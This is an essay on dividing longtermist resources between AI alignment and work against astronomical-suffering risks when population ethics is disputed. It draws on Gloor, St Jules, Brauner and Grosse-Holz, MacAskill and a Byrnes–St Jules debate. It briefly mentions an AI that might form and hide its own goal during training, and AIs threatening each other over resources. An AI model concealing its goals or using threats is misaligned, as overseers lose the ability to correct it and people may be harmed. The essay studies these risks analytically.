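# Combining AI alignment work with measures against s-risks: how to choose a mix of longtermist interventions when population ethics is uncertain

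## The question and the ideas behind it

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. People who act on it have to decide how to divide limited money and few trained researchers among projects. One of their main projects is AI alignment, research meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. They disagree about population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

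That disagreement affects the group's budget. Alignment work could make possible a very large and very good future, and on some views in population ethics little else matters as much. But it could also change how AI goes wrong. An AI whose goals are close to the intended ones, but wrong in an unlucky way, might cause far more suffering than an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human wishes. So the members who care most about preventing suffering can't be sure that the group's largest project does good by their own values. What mix of work should the group pay for, given that its members haven't settled which view is right and perhaps never will?

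### Longtermism, alignment and existential risk

Appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty usually concern the next few decades, or perhaps the next century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, contrast these with longtermism, the view that the right thing to do now may depend on effects thousands or even millions of years away. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, splits longtermism into a moral claim (future beings matter, and they make up most of those we could affect) and an empirical claim (we can predictably affect them for the better), which someone could doubt while accepting the moral one.

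The moral claim draws on estimates of how many minds the future could contain. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If anything like that happens, almost everyone who ever lives will live in the future, and small differences in how it goes will affect more beings than have lived so far.

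Alignment here means matching human intentions, which can be bad or careless. DiGiovanni treats it as neither sufficient nor necessary for avoiding suffering on a vast scale, because people could direct an aligned AI to do something terrible, and a misaligned AI might happen to cause little suffering.

The difference between extinction risk and existential risk matters for this question, though writers often use the terms as synonyms. An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002, also covers outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, such as a permanent world dictatorship that everybody survives. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for newcomers, introduced risks of astronomical suffering as the worst subclass of existential risks, then qualified the claim.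 If a universe were one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, a person who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard it as humanity's full potential. On that view, the outcome would be a suffering catastrophe but not an existential one, because nothing has curtailed humanity's potential.

### Population ethics

The simplest position is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, calculates this total as the number of people times their average well-being, so 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5 are equally good outcomes, with a total of 1,000 each. On this view, a new happy life is good in itself, whether or not it benefits anyone else, so extinction is bad because it prevents all the happy lives that would have followed.

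Many people don't accept that there is any reason to create a life just because it would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized this view as "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Such views are called person-affecting. Thornley defines them as views on which the moral weight of a person's welfare depends on that person's temporal or modal status (roughly, whether they already exist, or would exist whatever we chose).

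The narrowest version, on which merely possible people don't count at all, implies that the suffering a person would endure is no reason against creating them. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects by reversing Narveson's slogan, asking who would be against making people miserable and yet have nothing against making miserable people. The usual fix is the Asymmetry, which holds that creating someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating someone whose life contains more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) attributes this view to many of the philosophers who deny that adding a happy person would, in itself, improve the world.

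Negative-leaning views lead to a similar conclusion for a different reason. People who hold them can agree that new happiness is good, but they give suffering more weight. The strictest of these views are some forms of negative utilitarianism, on which no amount of happiness makes up for an increase in the worst suffering.

A simple example shows how much these views disagree. The world Small contains 100 people, each at well-being 10. The world Large contains the same 100 people, equally well off, plus 900 new people at 10 and 10 new people at −50, whose lives are torment.

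| View | What the 910 new people add | Better world |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 9,000 − 500 = 8,500 | Large |
| Narrow person-affecting view | Nothing | Neither |
| Asymmetry | At best 0 − 500 = −500 | Small |
| Negative-leaning view, suffering weighted 100 times | 9,000 − 50,000 = −41,000 | Small |

The last row depends entirely on how much more heavily suffering is weighted than happiness. At a weight of 18 the two worlds tie, and at a weight of five the ranking agrees with the total view. A view's recommendations therefore depend on the numbers as well as the principle, so *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (Gloor 2018) sorts views by what they recommend in practice. Upside-focused views mainly recommend making very good futures more likely, and downside-focused views mainly recommend making very bad ones less likely.

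Waiting for philosophers to agree on population ethics would be unwise. The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any world of flourishing people there is a better one in which a vast number of people have lives barely worth living. Person-affecting views have difficulties too, and Hilary Greaves has written that it is remarkably hard to state an acceptable theory on which adding people is neutral. Several impossibility theorems prove that no theory can satisfy every principle that seems obviously right, so everyone has to reject at least one, and thoughtful people disagree about which.

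### What counts as an s-risk

Sotala and Gloor (2017) defined a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth. In its revised form, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) also requires the suffering to be large relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the average amount across the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities, and it includes only suffering that people can influence.

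Gloor has given two reasons for the change. First, under the older wording, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants get occasional headaches could count as an s-risk, because enough headaches add up to more suffering than Earth has ever seen. The label seemed to imply that somebody ought to prevent the whole future. The researchers had never meant this, and they heard repeatedly that it put people off. Second, a risk that is tiny compared with other risks of suffering isn't worth working on, even for someone who cares only about suffering, and calling it an s-risk makes s-risks in general look unimportant.

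The new condition makes more sense if it compares the future with an event to the future without it. Suppose the event has probability *p* and would cause suffering *S*, and that all other causes together contribute *R* in expectation. Expected future suffering is then *X* = *pS* + *R*. The event adds *S* to the suffering that would otherwise occur, and it qualifies as an s-risk if *S* is large relative to *X*. If we instead measured how far the event would raise suffering above *X*, we would get *S* + *R* − *X*, or (1 − *p*)*S*. This shrinks towards zero as the event becomes certain, so a catastrophe that was almost sure to happen would wrongly fail to count as an s-risk.

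Even on that reading, a risk can stop being an s-risk because we learn something about a different risk. Suppose one event has a 10% chance of causing 1 unit of suffering, where each unit is an astronomical amount, and a second, independent event has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 100,000 units. Expected suffering is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 units, and the first event would cause five times that, so it qualifies as an s-risk. If the probability of the second event rises to 1%, expected suffering rises to about 1,000 units, and the first event no longer qualifies, though it is exactly as likely and as bad as before. This probably suits a group dividing a budget, which wants to know where most of the avoidable suffering lies, but it means that there is no fixed list of s-risks.

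A future that is good for nearly everyone in it can still contain an s-risk. Gloor's example is an astronomically large population in which 99% of individuals are very well off and 1% suffer greatly. On upside-focused views, that future may be well worth bringing about. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more extreme example, a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. This example may not fit the Center's current definition, which requires the suffering to be significant relative to expected future suffering. A one-in-a-million chance of 10^33 suffering beings would alone make the expected number 10^27, and 10^25 is 1% of that.

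People still use the term "s-risk" in different ways. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation, defines s-risks by astronomical scale alone in its introduction to the subject. Under either definition, calling something an s-risk doesn't imply that it is likely or that anyone can do anything about it.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and two kinds of mix

Moral uncertainty is a state of an individual. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria. She may know all the relevant facts and still not know what she ought to do. This differs from moral disagreement, which occurs between people and can exist even when none of them is uncertain.

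A committee of ten can be split 70/30 between the total view and the Asymmetry in two ways. Seven members may be sure of the total view and three sure of the Asymmetry, or every member may give the total view a 70% chance of being right and the Asymmetry 30%. Members of the divided committee want different things, so they have to bargain, take turns or find projects that both sides can accept. Members of the uncertain committee all want the same thing, and a good new philosophical argument would help each of them. Gloor (2018) distinguishes these situations and argues that the reason from cooperation is stronger and more widely applicable than the reason from uncertainty, because it also applies to people who have made up their minds. Gloor adds that someone who is truly unsure about values has no motive to grab an advantage for one of them.

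Both committees will end up with a portfolio, which is any division of a community's money and labour among interventions. A package is a portfolio built so that one part makes up for harm that another part may do. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* (St Jules, 2020) gives an example. A campaign that raises the price of fish may lead shoppers to eat more chicken, and one that raises the price of chicken may lead them to eat more fish. Someone who can't compare a fish's suffering with a chicken's can't tell whether either campaign does good on its own. Running both campaigns at suitable strengths can reduce consumption of both fish and chicken.

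### How the proposal took shape

Calls for compromise appeared early in the writing on s-risks. Sotala and Gloor observed in 2017 that some interventions might reduce extinction risk while raising s-risks, or the reverse, and that people with different values would then favor opposing interventions. They suggested looking for interventions without this trade-off, which everyone could pursue together. This standard is demanding because each intervention has to avoid increasing either risk. Daniel was more relaxed in a talk the same year, where he expected a "plurality of priorities", with some people working on extinction and others on s-risks.

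Gloor's 2018 essay loosened the standard by recommending a portfolio with many interventions that are valuable on both upside- and downside-focused views, and few that harm one side without a much greater benefit to the other. Where work to reduce extinction risk might do harm on downside-focused views, Gloor proposed offsetting some of that harm through targeted efforts against s-risks, for instance in AI. Gloor judged alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive on downside-focused views if researchers gave little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they gave them a lot.

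St Jules stated the general principle in 2020, mostly with examples about global poverty and animals. A portfolio of interventions can be robustly positive, meaning better in expectation than doing nothing on every moral and empirical view taken seriously, even when each intervention in it might be harmful on one of those views. St Jules also asked whether individuals should hedge in this way or whether a community should do it as a whole. St Jules doubted that there is any fundamental reason to decide as a community, since its boundaries are fairly arbitrary, and saw coordination as only a practical reason to do so.

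In 2023 Gloor combined these ideas in an appeal to alignment researchers, this time reasoning at the level of the longtermist community. Gloor now thought it hard to say whether extra alignment work raises or lowers s-risks, and that the answer mattered less than people supposed. Gloor proposed that the community could act without first settling population ethics or the overall effect of alignment work on s-risks. It could fund and staff alignment work alongside targeted s-risk measures (interventions chosen to make a specific kind of s-risk less likely or less severe), in amounts that make successful alignment more likely and reduce s-risks on balance. Under this proposal, people should lean towards the tasks for which they would give up the least other valuable work, including some that matter most on views they don't hold.

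## How population ethics changes the ranking of futures

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* sorts views by what they recommend in practice, so a view's label depends on empirical beliefs as well as values. Someone who thinks happiness and suffering matter equally may still count as downside-focused if they believe it is easier to prevent dystopias than to build utopias.

A view's label can therefore differ from what its theory would suggest. Person-affecting views are usually downside-focused because they give little or no value to creating new happy lives. But if people alive today could live for an extremely long time and be happier than anyone has yet been, someone who cared only about existing people might devote all their efforts to securing such lives. Gloor would count this view as upside-focused, provided the prospect was realistic and the risk of long, miserable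 lives was small.

### Four futures and the largest gap

Gloor compares four futures, all lasting equally long:

- **Business as usual.** Earth stays the only planet with suffering on it, as far as anyone knows, and poverty, disease and factory farms continue.
- **Astronomical suffering.** Space colonisation creates a vast population. Nine tenths of it suffers moderately, one tenth suffers strongly or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness.
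- **Small paradise.** Technology abolishes suffering and everyone is extremely happy, but only on Earth.
- **Astronomical paradise.** The same thing happens across many galaxies.

Upside- and downside-focused people can agree on the order of these futures, from astronomical suffering at the bottom to astronomical paradise at the top, but they disagree about how much better each future is than the one below it. The largest gap in value matters most for choosing what to work on, because shifting probability across it does the most good or harm. On upside-focused views, this gap lies just below astronomical paradise, and a small paradise is hardly better than the present. On downside-focused views, it lies just above astronomical suffering.

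The table uses invented numbers to compare the average score per being in each future. Moderate suffering scores −2, unbearable suffering −10 and the greatest happiness +10, with all suffering scores multiplied by a weight. The astronomical populations are treated as equally large, so anything confined to Earth is close to zero by comparison. The table also adds a fifth future, "flawed paradise", which is Gloor's vast population of 99% happy beings (+10) and 1% miserable ones (−10).

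| Future | Suffering weighted 1 | Weighted 10 | Weighted 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | −2.8 | −28 | −280 |
| Business as usual | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Small paradise | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Flawed paradise | 9.8 | 8.9 | −0.1 |
| Astronomical paradise | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If happiness and suffering count equally, the step up to astronomical paradise is the largest. Once suffering counts about four times as much as happiness, the step down to astronomical suffering is larger.

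Gloor sets a much higher threshold, counting a view as downside-focused only if it treats reducing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or even 1,000 times more important than creating the best happiness. At lower weights, Gloor thinks the priorities become unclear and depend on details. The thresholds probably differ mainly because the table ignores how likely each future is. Gloor expects futures as bad as astronomical suffering to be very rare, and expects most futures with a lot of suffering to contain happiness too, sometimes "a sea of happiness and some islands of suffering". If flawed paradises are the typical bad case, a weight of four changes very little, because the table's score for flawed paradise only drops to zero at a weight of 99. That figure depends on the scores chosen, but in general, the smaller the share of victims, the more weight their suffering needs before it outweighs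 everyone else's happiness.

The meaning of a weight of 100 is also unclear, because there is no unit for measuring happiness against suffering. For the far future, the relevant comparison is between the best and worst states that technology could produce, and presumably no one has experienced either. Most people would say the worst pain they can imagine is stronger than the greatest pleasure. This may be an accident of evolution, which selected more strongly against animals being able to give themselves endless pleasure than against their being able to give themselves endless pain. If so, engineered minds might be capable of happiness as intense as any suffering. Others think the difference is inherent in happiness and suffering, and that no technology will remove it.

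Beliefs about probability can also outweigh values. Suppose someone weights suffering at 10, so that astronomical suffering is 28 below business as usual and astronomical paradise is 10 above it. If they could either cut the risk of astronomical suffering from 2% to 1% or raise the chance of astronomical paradise from 20% to 30%, the first would be worth 0.28 and the second 1. This person should work on paradise, even though by their values the worst future is nearly three times as bad as the best one is good. Gloor is more pessimistic, and guesses that a future with near-maximal happiness is about 40 times less likely than the whole range of futures in which space colonisation leads to far less happiness. Gloor also lists developments that would help raise this estimate, perhaps to a 10% chance of some kind of utopia if humanity settles space. One is many countries outlawing factory farming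 in the next couple of decades, especially for reasons other than cost.

For people who hold a downside-focused view, building a utopia is a poor way to reduce suffering. Gloor imagines a 10% chance of business as usual and a 10% chance of astronomical suffering. If the first contains one unit of suffering and the second a billion, turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units in expectation. Shifting one percentage point of probability from astronomical suffering to business as usual would prevent about ten million.

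### A paradise with misery in it

Flawed paradise is the hard case because the two kinds of view can disagree about whether it is worth having at all. Upside-focused people would rank it close to astronomical paradise. Gloor thinks weakly downside-focused people would rank it roughly level with business as usual, and strongly downside-focused people would rank it well below that, toward astronomical suffering.

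Expressing the number of victims as a percentage can make it sound small. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme, unrelenting suffering of trillions of beings, and calls this the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem". Many people feel that it could not, but intuitions about such large numbers may be unreliable.

Mogensen (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from general principles in *The weight of suffering*. One premise is that some populations in terrible suffering are worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Another is that adding any number of happy lives makes the world worse if enough bad lives, even slightly bad ones, are added with them. Replacing those slightly bad lives with one of the terrible populations makes the outcome even worse, by the first premise, so no happy population, however large, can make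 up for the terrible one. A defender of the total view would reject the first premise, because on that view enough small harms add up to more than any large one. The drawback is that a vast number of slightly bad lives could then be worse than a population in agony.

People on both sides can still agree on what to do about a flawed paradise. If a specific problem causes the suffering of the 1%, almost everyone would want to solve it without affecting the other 99%. Only people who care almost exclusively about suffering would be glad to prevent the whole future to prevent the problem. Gloor takes this as a strong reason to choose targeted methods.

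### Does preventing extinction do good?

On the total view, human extinction is close to the worst possible outcome. It is harder to evaluate on downside-focused views. Extinction would prevent our descendants from causing suffering on other planets, but also from relieving it there. Gloor considers the lost chance to relieve suffering less important because the observable universe looks empty.

However, most nuclear wars and pandemics wouldn't kill everyone. Gloor estimates that about 80–93% of the large ones would only delay space colonisation, because the survivors would eventually rebuild. The delay itself hardly matters, since galaxies last for billions of years. So the effect of preventing such a catastrophe depends on how likely recovery is and how the second civilisation would compare with ours.

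Let *q* be the chance of recovery, *s* the suffering we should expect from our present civilisation if it settles space, and *s′* the suffering we should expect from a rebuilt one. Expected suffering is *qs′* with the catastrophe and *s* without it, so prevention reduces expected suffering if *s′* is greater than *s*/*q*. At Gloor's figures, the rebuilt civilisation would have to produce at least about 8% to 25% more suffering than ours.

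Gloor thinks a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse, perhaps with harsher values or a more dangerous arms race, but still tentatively concludes that preventing these catastrophes increases the risk of astronomical suffering overall. This conclusion looks fragile, because nobody can forecast the values of a civilisation that doesn't exist yet to within 25%. A downside-focused person therefore has little reason to be confident even about whether the effect is good or bad. Extinction caused by AI is a separate case, because the AI might well settle space itself.

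Brauner and Grosse-Holz make the most thorough case on the other side in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They first considered a future that extends today's world into space, and found that its value depended on how they weighted animals. The future came out good, because of happy humans, when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number, which made small wild animals count for more.

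Brauner and Grosse-Holz also make a more general argument about what future people will want. Those people's values might match the ones we would hold after careful reflection, be unrelated to them, or be their exact opposite. Exact opposites make up a tiny part of the possible values, so people with powerful technology should on average do more of what we would want than of what we would hate. They admit that indifference can also be devastating, since people built factory farms because they wanted meat, and the suffering was a side effect. The argument gives some reason for optimism to someone who weights happiness and suffering equally. It gives much less to a downside-focused person, because it still allows for a flawed paradise, in which a civilisation mostly pursues good things but torments a few beings along the way.

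Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue to pessimists that if humans disappear, another species on Earth or an alien civilisation might colonise space instead, and its values would probably be further from ours. If this happens with probability *p* and causes *x* times as much suffering as our descendants would, saving humanity reduces suffering only if *px* is greater than 1. When *p* is a half, for example, *x* must be greater than 2. These other colonisers would also arrive late, perhaps after hundreds of millions of years, and could reach less of the universe. We know of only one species that might colonise space, so any figure for *x* is a guess.

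By the same calculation, other civilisations could lower the stakes of preventing extinction for everyone. According to the existence neutrality hypothesis, little changes if humanity never settles space, because others would use most of the same resources about as well. If they would produce three quarters of the value that our descendants would, preventing extinction is worth only a quarter of what upside-focused people usually suppose. If they would also cause three quarters of the suffering, any harm that downside-focused people see in preventing extinction shrinks to a quarter as well.

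A more practical argument is that work to prevent extinction from pandemics and nuclear war also prevents smaller catastrophes, which are much more likely, and often encourages countries to cooperate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that preventing the smaller catastrophes adds half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. This gives downside-focused people a good reason to view such work favorably, but if they want stability and cooperation, they may get more of both by working on them directly.

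The two sides are closer than they first appear. Brauner and Grosse-Holz grant that, on the most sceptical view they consider, targeted work against extinction probably looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral". Gloor calls it unpromising and possibly negative. Neither assessment gives downside-focused people a reason to oppose this work strongly, and Gloor adds that they should not try to make extinction more likely. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and reducing the risk can be part of a fair compromise. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that extinction would cause 7.6 billion premature deaths by killing everyone alive, which would be an enormous harm even if creating happy people had no value.

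### Survival and the quality of the future

According to more recent work, even longtermists with upside-focused views may have reason to focus less on survival. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding a catastrophe such as extinction this century, from flourishing, which is how good the future will be if we survive. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and the expected value of the future if we do is 10% of that of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the expected value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

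Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, defend something like the 10% figure, even for a civilisation that has avoided disaster. They argue that a rich, free and peaceful society could make one moral mistake and lose most of the value it might have had. For instance, it might tolerate some suffering for the sake of people's autonomy when suffering matters far more than its members think. They also note that on some suffering-focused views, any large-scale settlement of other star systems might be a moral catastrophe.

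These calculations show that quality has more room for improvement, but not that anyone can improve it. MacAskill considers this the best argument against prioritising quality, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are similarly important.

Downside-focused people can use most of this reasoning if they drop the assumption that the future will be good in expectation. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance of surviving and *F* is the expected value of the future if we do. It assumes that *F* is positive, which strongly downside-focused people doubt. If *F* is negative, raising *S* lowers the expected value of the future. Raising *F* increases it whether *F* starts above or below zero, so people who disagree about whether the future will be good can still agree that improving it is worthwhile,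 though they may disagree about what counts as an improvement.

Forethought also points out that the worlds we save from catastrophe are probably worse than average. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing (*F*) of 19%, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and flourishing of 1%. The average value of *F* is 10%. But if our work prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and the expected value of the future we saved is only 1.9%.

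Suppose instead that the badly run world has a value of −1% rather than 1%. The average is still 9%, which most people would call a future worth protecting, but the worlds that we save are worth 0.95 × (−1%) + 0.05 × 19% = 0. So even someone who is optimistic about the future on average should care about which futures their work makes more likely.

The series contains little about futures worse than nothing. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, from April 2026, Moorhouse explained that this was to keep the argument focused. He added that neither author thinks such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. MacAskill also accepts that s-risks could be the top priority, depending on one's values and how much anyone can do about them.

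### Letting descendants decide

According to the option-value argument, someone who doesn't know whether the future will be good might want to prevent extinction so that humanity can decide later whether to settle space. Extinction is permanent, whereas a surviving humanity can study population ethics for as long as it likes before deciding. If our descendants find that a downside-focused view is right, they can choose not to settle space, or expand very carefully. Some people conclude that preventing extinction should be a top priority even for someone who gives upside-focused views only a 1–20% chance of being right.

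Gloor replies that our descendants could use this option only in the futures where it is least needed. To turn back, they would have to be wise, altruistic and able to restrain everyone who wanted to go ahead. People like that would probably have avoided most of the suffering anyway. Most of the expected suffering lies in futures where something goes wrong by accident and compassionate people lose control. If 90% of it lies in such futures, perfect decisions in all the others can prevent at most 10%.

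Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree, although the option-value argument would have helped their case. They add that a little moral progress isn't enough, because our descendants would have to pass a high threshold in values, knowledge and ability to coordinate, all at once. In a model where the value of the future most likely lay between −0.9 and 0.9, they put the value of the option at 0.07.

*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post from October 2023, collects several versions of this reply. In one, DiGiovanni points out that if people settle distant stars before they finish reflecting, the distances could make it very hard for them to agree on anything afterwards. A commenter on the post doubts that reflection would help much, because many people believe in harsh retribution, or would accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, and might still hold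 these views after a thousand years of thought.

Gloor concedes that option value counts for something. Some risk of suffering would remain even after long reflection, and wise descendants could reduce it. They might also discover a great deal of existing suffering elsewhere in the universe, which only a surviving civilisation could relieve. And if most people came to hold upside-focused views after careful thought, that might be a sign that the future will go better by the standards of those views than it now appears. Gloor thinks these points are too weak to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives upside-focused views only a small chance of being right, but highly relevant for someone who gives them a reasonably large one.

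For people divided between the two kinds of view, Gloor considers it safer to improve the future we get if humanity survives. Doing so is probably at least as important on upside-focused views as ensuring survival, and its value depends less on which view of population ethics is right. Gloor's main candidates for this work are AI policy and AI alignment.

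## Why alignment work might raise or lower s-risks

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an intervention's overall effect is good or bad. People can have this uncertainty for different reasons, and the reason affects what they should do.

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 40% chance of causing 5. On average it prevents 4 units. Anyone who trusts these numbers and judges projects by their average effect should support it, even without knowing how it will turn out.

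Now suppose nobody can justify the 60%, and every figure from 10% to 90% seems defensible. The average could then be anywhere from 3.5 units caused to 8.5 prevented, so it is unclear whether the expected value is positive or negative. It would still be unclear if the project also prevented one more unit for certain, because the range would still include zero.

People can also agree on exactly what a project will do but disagree about whether that is good, and no further facts about AI would settle their disagreement. They would disagree in this way about a project that was sure to bring about Gloor's flawed paradise.

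Alignment work probably raises all of these problems at once. Most of the argument about it concerns expected value, but moral views also matter because they determine how much weight the worst outcomes get.

### How alignment could reduce suffering

*Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* gives reasons to doubt that an AI with no interest in people would leave behind a lifeless universe free of suffering. More resources help with almost any goal, so a superintelligent AI would probably settle space and build vast numbers of computers there. Some of the programs on those computers might be able to suffer. Gloor's examples include robot overseers, robot scientists, subagents inside a larger AI, and simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain sentient animals. If the AI's goals gave no weight to suffering, it would run such programs for even the slightest benefit.

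An AI whose goals included concern for suffering would accept small losses to avoid it. It might run fewer or coarser simulations, or use slightly less efficient robots that were happy most of the time. This is one way superintelligence could be a cure for s-risks as well as a cause, as Sotala and Gloor put it. Nobody knows whether software can suffer, but Gloor argues that even a 5% chance matters a great deal at this scale.

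This benefit depends on people wanting the AI to care about suffering, since alignment only makes the AI do what they intend. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) treats uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values as a separate category of risk. Such an AI might expand factory farming, or copy lives that contain severe, chronic suffering, while following values that are common today.

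### How alignment could increase suffering

The best-known danger is a near miss, in which an AI ends up with goals slightly different from the intended ones. Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering gives two deliberately simple examples. In the first, developers give an AI a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximise them, but an error reverses a sign and the AI minimises them instead, so a more accurate description makes the result worse. In the second, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it fills the galaxies with minds that have severe depression or anxiety. Each mind would suffer much less than in the first case, because the AI wouldn't be aiming at suffering.

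Something like the first example happened in 2016, when hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A campaign aide meant to reply that the email was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and the hackers got into Podesta's account. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm. Engineers can guard against simple sign errors, for instance by having independent teams specify the goal, so the bigger worry is subtler mistakes with a similar effect.

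Near misses are especially worrying for people who mainly want to prevent suffering, because things could get so much worse. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it physically could. Giving an AI concern for suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, while a sign error could produce the maximum. On these numbers, the attempt does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a sign error is above one in a million. Someone who values happiness equally has much more to gain from success, so a risk that small would hardly matter to them. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and draws no overall conclusion from it. The calculation also leaves out ways to make a sign error less likely than one in a million.

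A near miss also isn't always worse than a complete miss. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness might still have learned enough about human values to avoid creating minds in the worst agony. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would not avoid creating such minds if they were useful to it.

Successful alignment could also serve bad intentions. Gloor imagines rulers who hate some group of people, or a settlement that gives everyone, including a few sadists, an astronomical share of resources to use as they like. Less dramatically, well-meaning people might lock in an AI's definition of suffering too early and leave out, say, insect-like digital minds. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but one with human goals might create many more of them, for example in nature simulations that people enjoy watching.

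Having human values could also make an AI a target for threats. A rival AI could try to get its resources by threatening to do things that humans would hate. Threatening a paperclip maximiser with human suffering would gain the rival nothing. An AI with human values could therefore lead another AI to cause suffering, even without harming anyone itself.

Finally, humans value sentient life and would probably create a lot of it. If an indifferent AI wiped us out, there might be nobody left who wanted to spread it through the galaxies. Successful alignment would therefore probably lead to many more sentient beings, and even if only a small proportion were miserable, the total suffering could be enormous.

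### The dartboard

In *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* (October 2021), St Jules asked people working on AI safety how they knew that the benefits of their work outweighed the harms. The problem was that work against s-risks often makes extinction less likely too, and some of the extinctions it prevents would have involved little suffering.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who declared a conflict of interest, replied that the question rested on the wrong comparison. An AI might try to do what people want, try to do something weirdly and vaguely related to it, or pursue a random goal. Byrnes accepted that a random goal might cause less suffering than a vaguely related one, but didn't think random goals were likely. He argued that everybody who builds an AI wants it to do what they want, and that obvious techniques would get its goals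 roughly right even without an alignment community, whose task was to get them from roughly right to right.

Byrnes compared alignment work to improving our aim at a dartboard. The bullseye, which stands for the peace and prosperity that almost everyone wants, scores very well, but some other parts of the board score terribly. A dart that misses the board scores zero. Better aim could therefore do harm if we would otherwise miss the board, because the dart might land on one of the terrible parts. If we would hit the board anyway, better aim brings the dart closer to the bullseye.

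Let *h* be the chance that the AI's goals end up at least close to the intended goals, and *b* the chance that they match them if so. The chance of a near miss is then *h*(1 − *b*). If a fixed share of near misses is terrible, the risk of a terrible near miss is proportional to *h*(1 − *b*).

Suppose companies on their own would reach *h* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2, and the alignment community raises *b* to 0.4. The chance of a near miss falls from 0.76 to 0.57, as Byrnes would expect. But if companies on their own would reach only *h* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, and the community doubles these to 0.6 and 0.4, the chance of a near miss rises from 0.24 to 0.36.

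Byrnes's argument therefore works only if *h* is high without the community's help, and Byrnes admitted that this depends on the kind of AI people build. In some designs, an AI might develop its own goal during training and hide it, and that goal could be as arbitrary as wanting its field of view to be all white.

St Jules wasn't convinced that *h* would be high, and doubted that better aim would help even if it were. Goals lie on a continuum from random to intended, so if moving toward the intended goal is dangerous at first, someone has to explain why it stops being dangerous closer in. An AI whose goal is closer to the intended one might care more about creating sentient beings and have more reason to come into conflict with others. Byrnes can reject this second objection only if goals near the intended one lead to less expected suffering than goals further away, which the dartboard analogy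 assumes without proof.

Byrnes then suggested that they had different fields in mind. St Jules might be thinking of attempts to give an AI the full range of human values, whereas Byrnes meant research on preventing catastrophic accidents, in which researchers might conclude that nobody should make such attempts. St Jules replied that the two are hard to separate in practice. Once researchers publish work on teaching values to machines, others can build on it, even if the safety community decides that the method is too risky.

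Byrnes illustrated why planning usually beats not planning by imagining two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a new board game. One studies the rulebook while the other throws it away and watches television. Byrnes would bet on the first team, though neither has had any practice. The example is a good answer to someone who thinks we can never know anything in advance, but it is less effective against St Jules, whose concern is closer to a game with two scores, where skill at raising one might lower the other.

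By the end they had narrowed their disagreement to how much technical safety work is harmless. Both accepted that some safety publications might do harm on some reasonable views. Byrnes proposed that others help on some reasonable views and do no harm on any, and thought most technical work was of this kind. St Jules thought the share was much lower and, in support, quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, who found many AI-related projects nearly as likely to do net harm as good. Byrnes answered that Muehlhauser mostly worked on governance, where this might well be true.

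### What would happen anyway

Byrnes's first reply applies to any estimate of what alignment work does. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build AI that follows instructions, so they would do some alignment work even without the alignment community. An estimate should therefore compare the future with the community's work to the future with only the work companies would do anyway.

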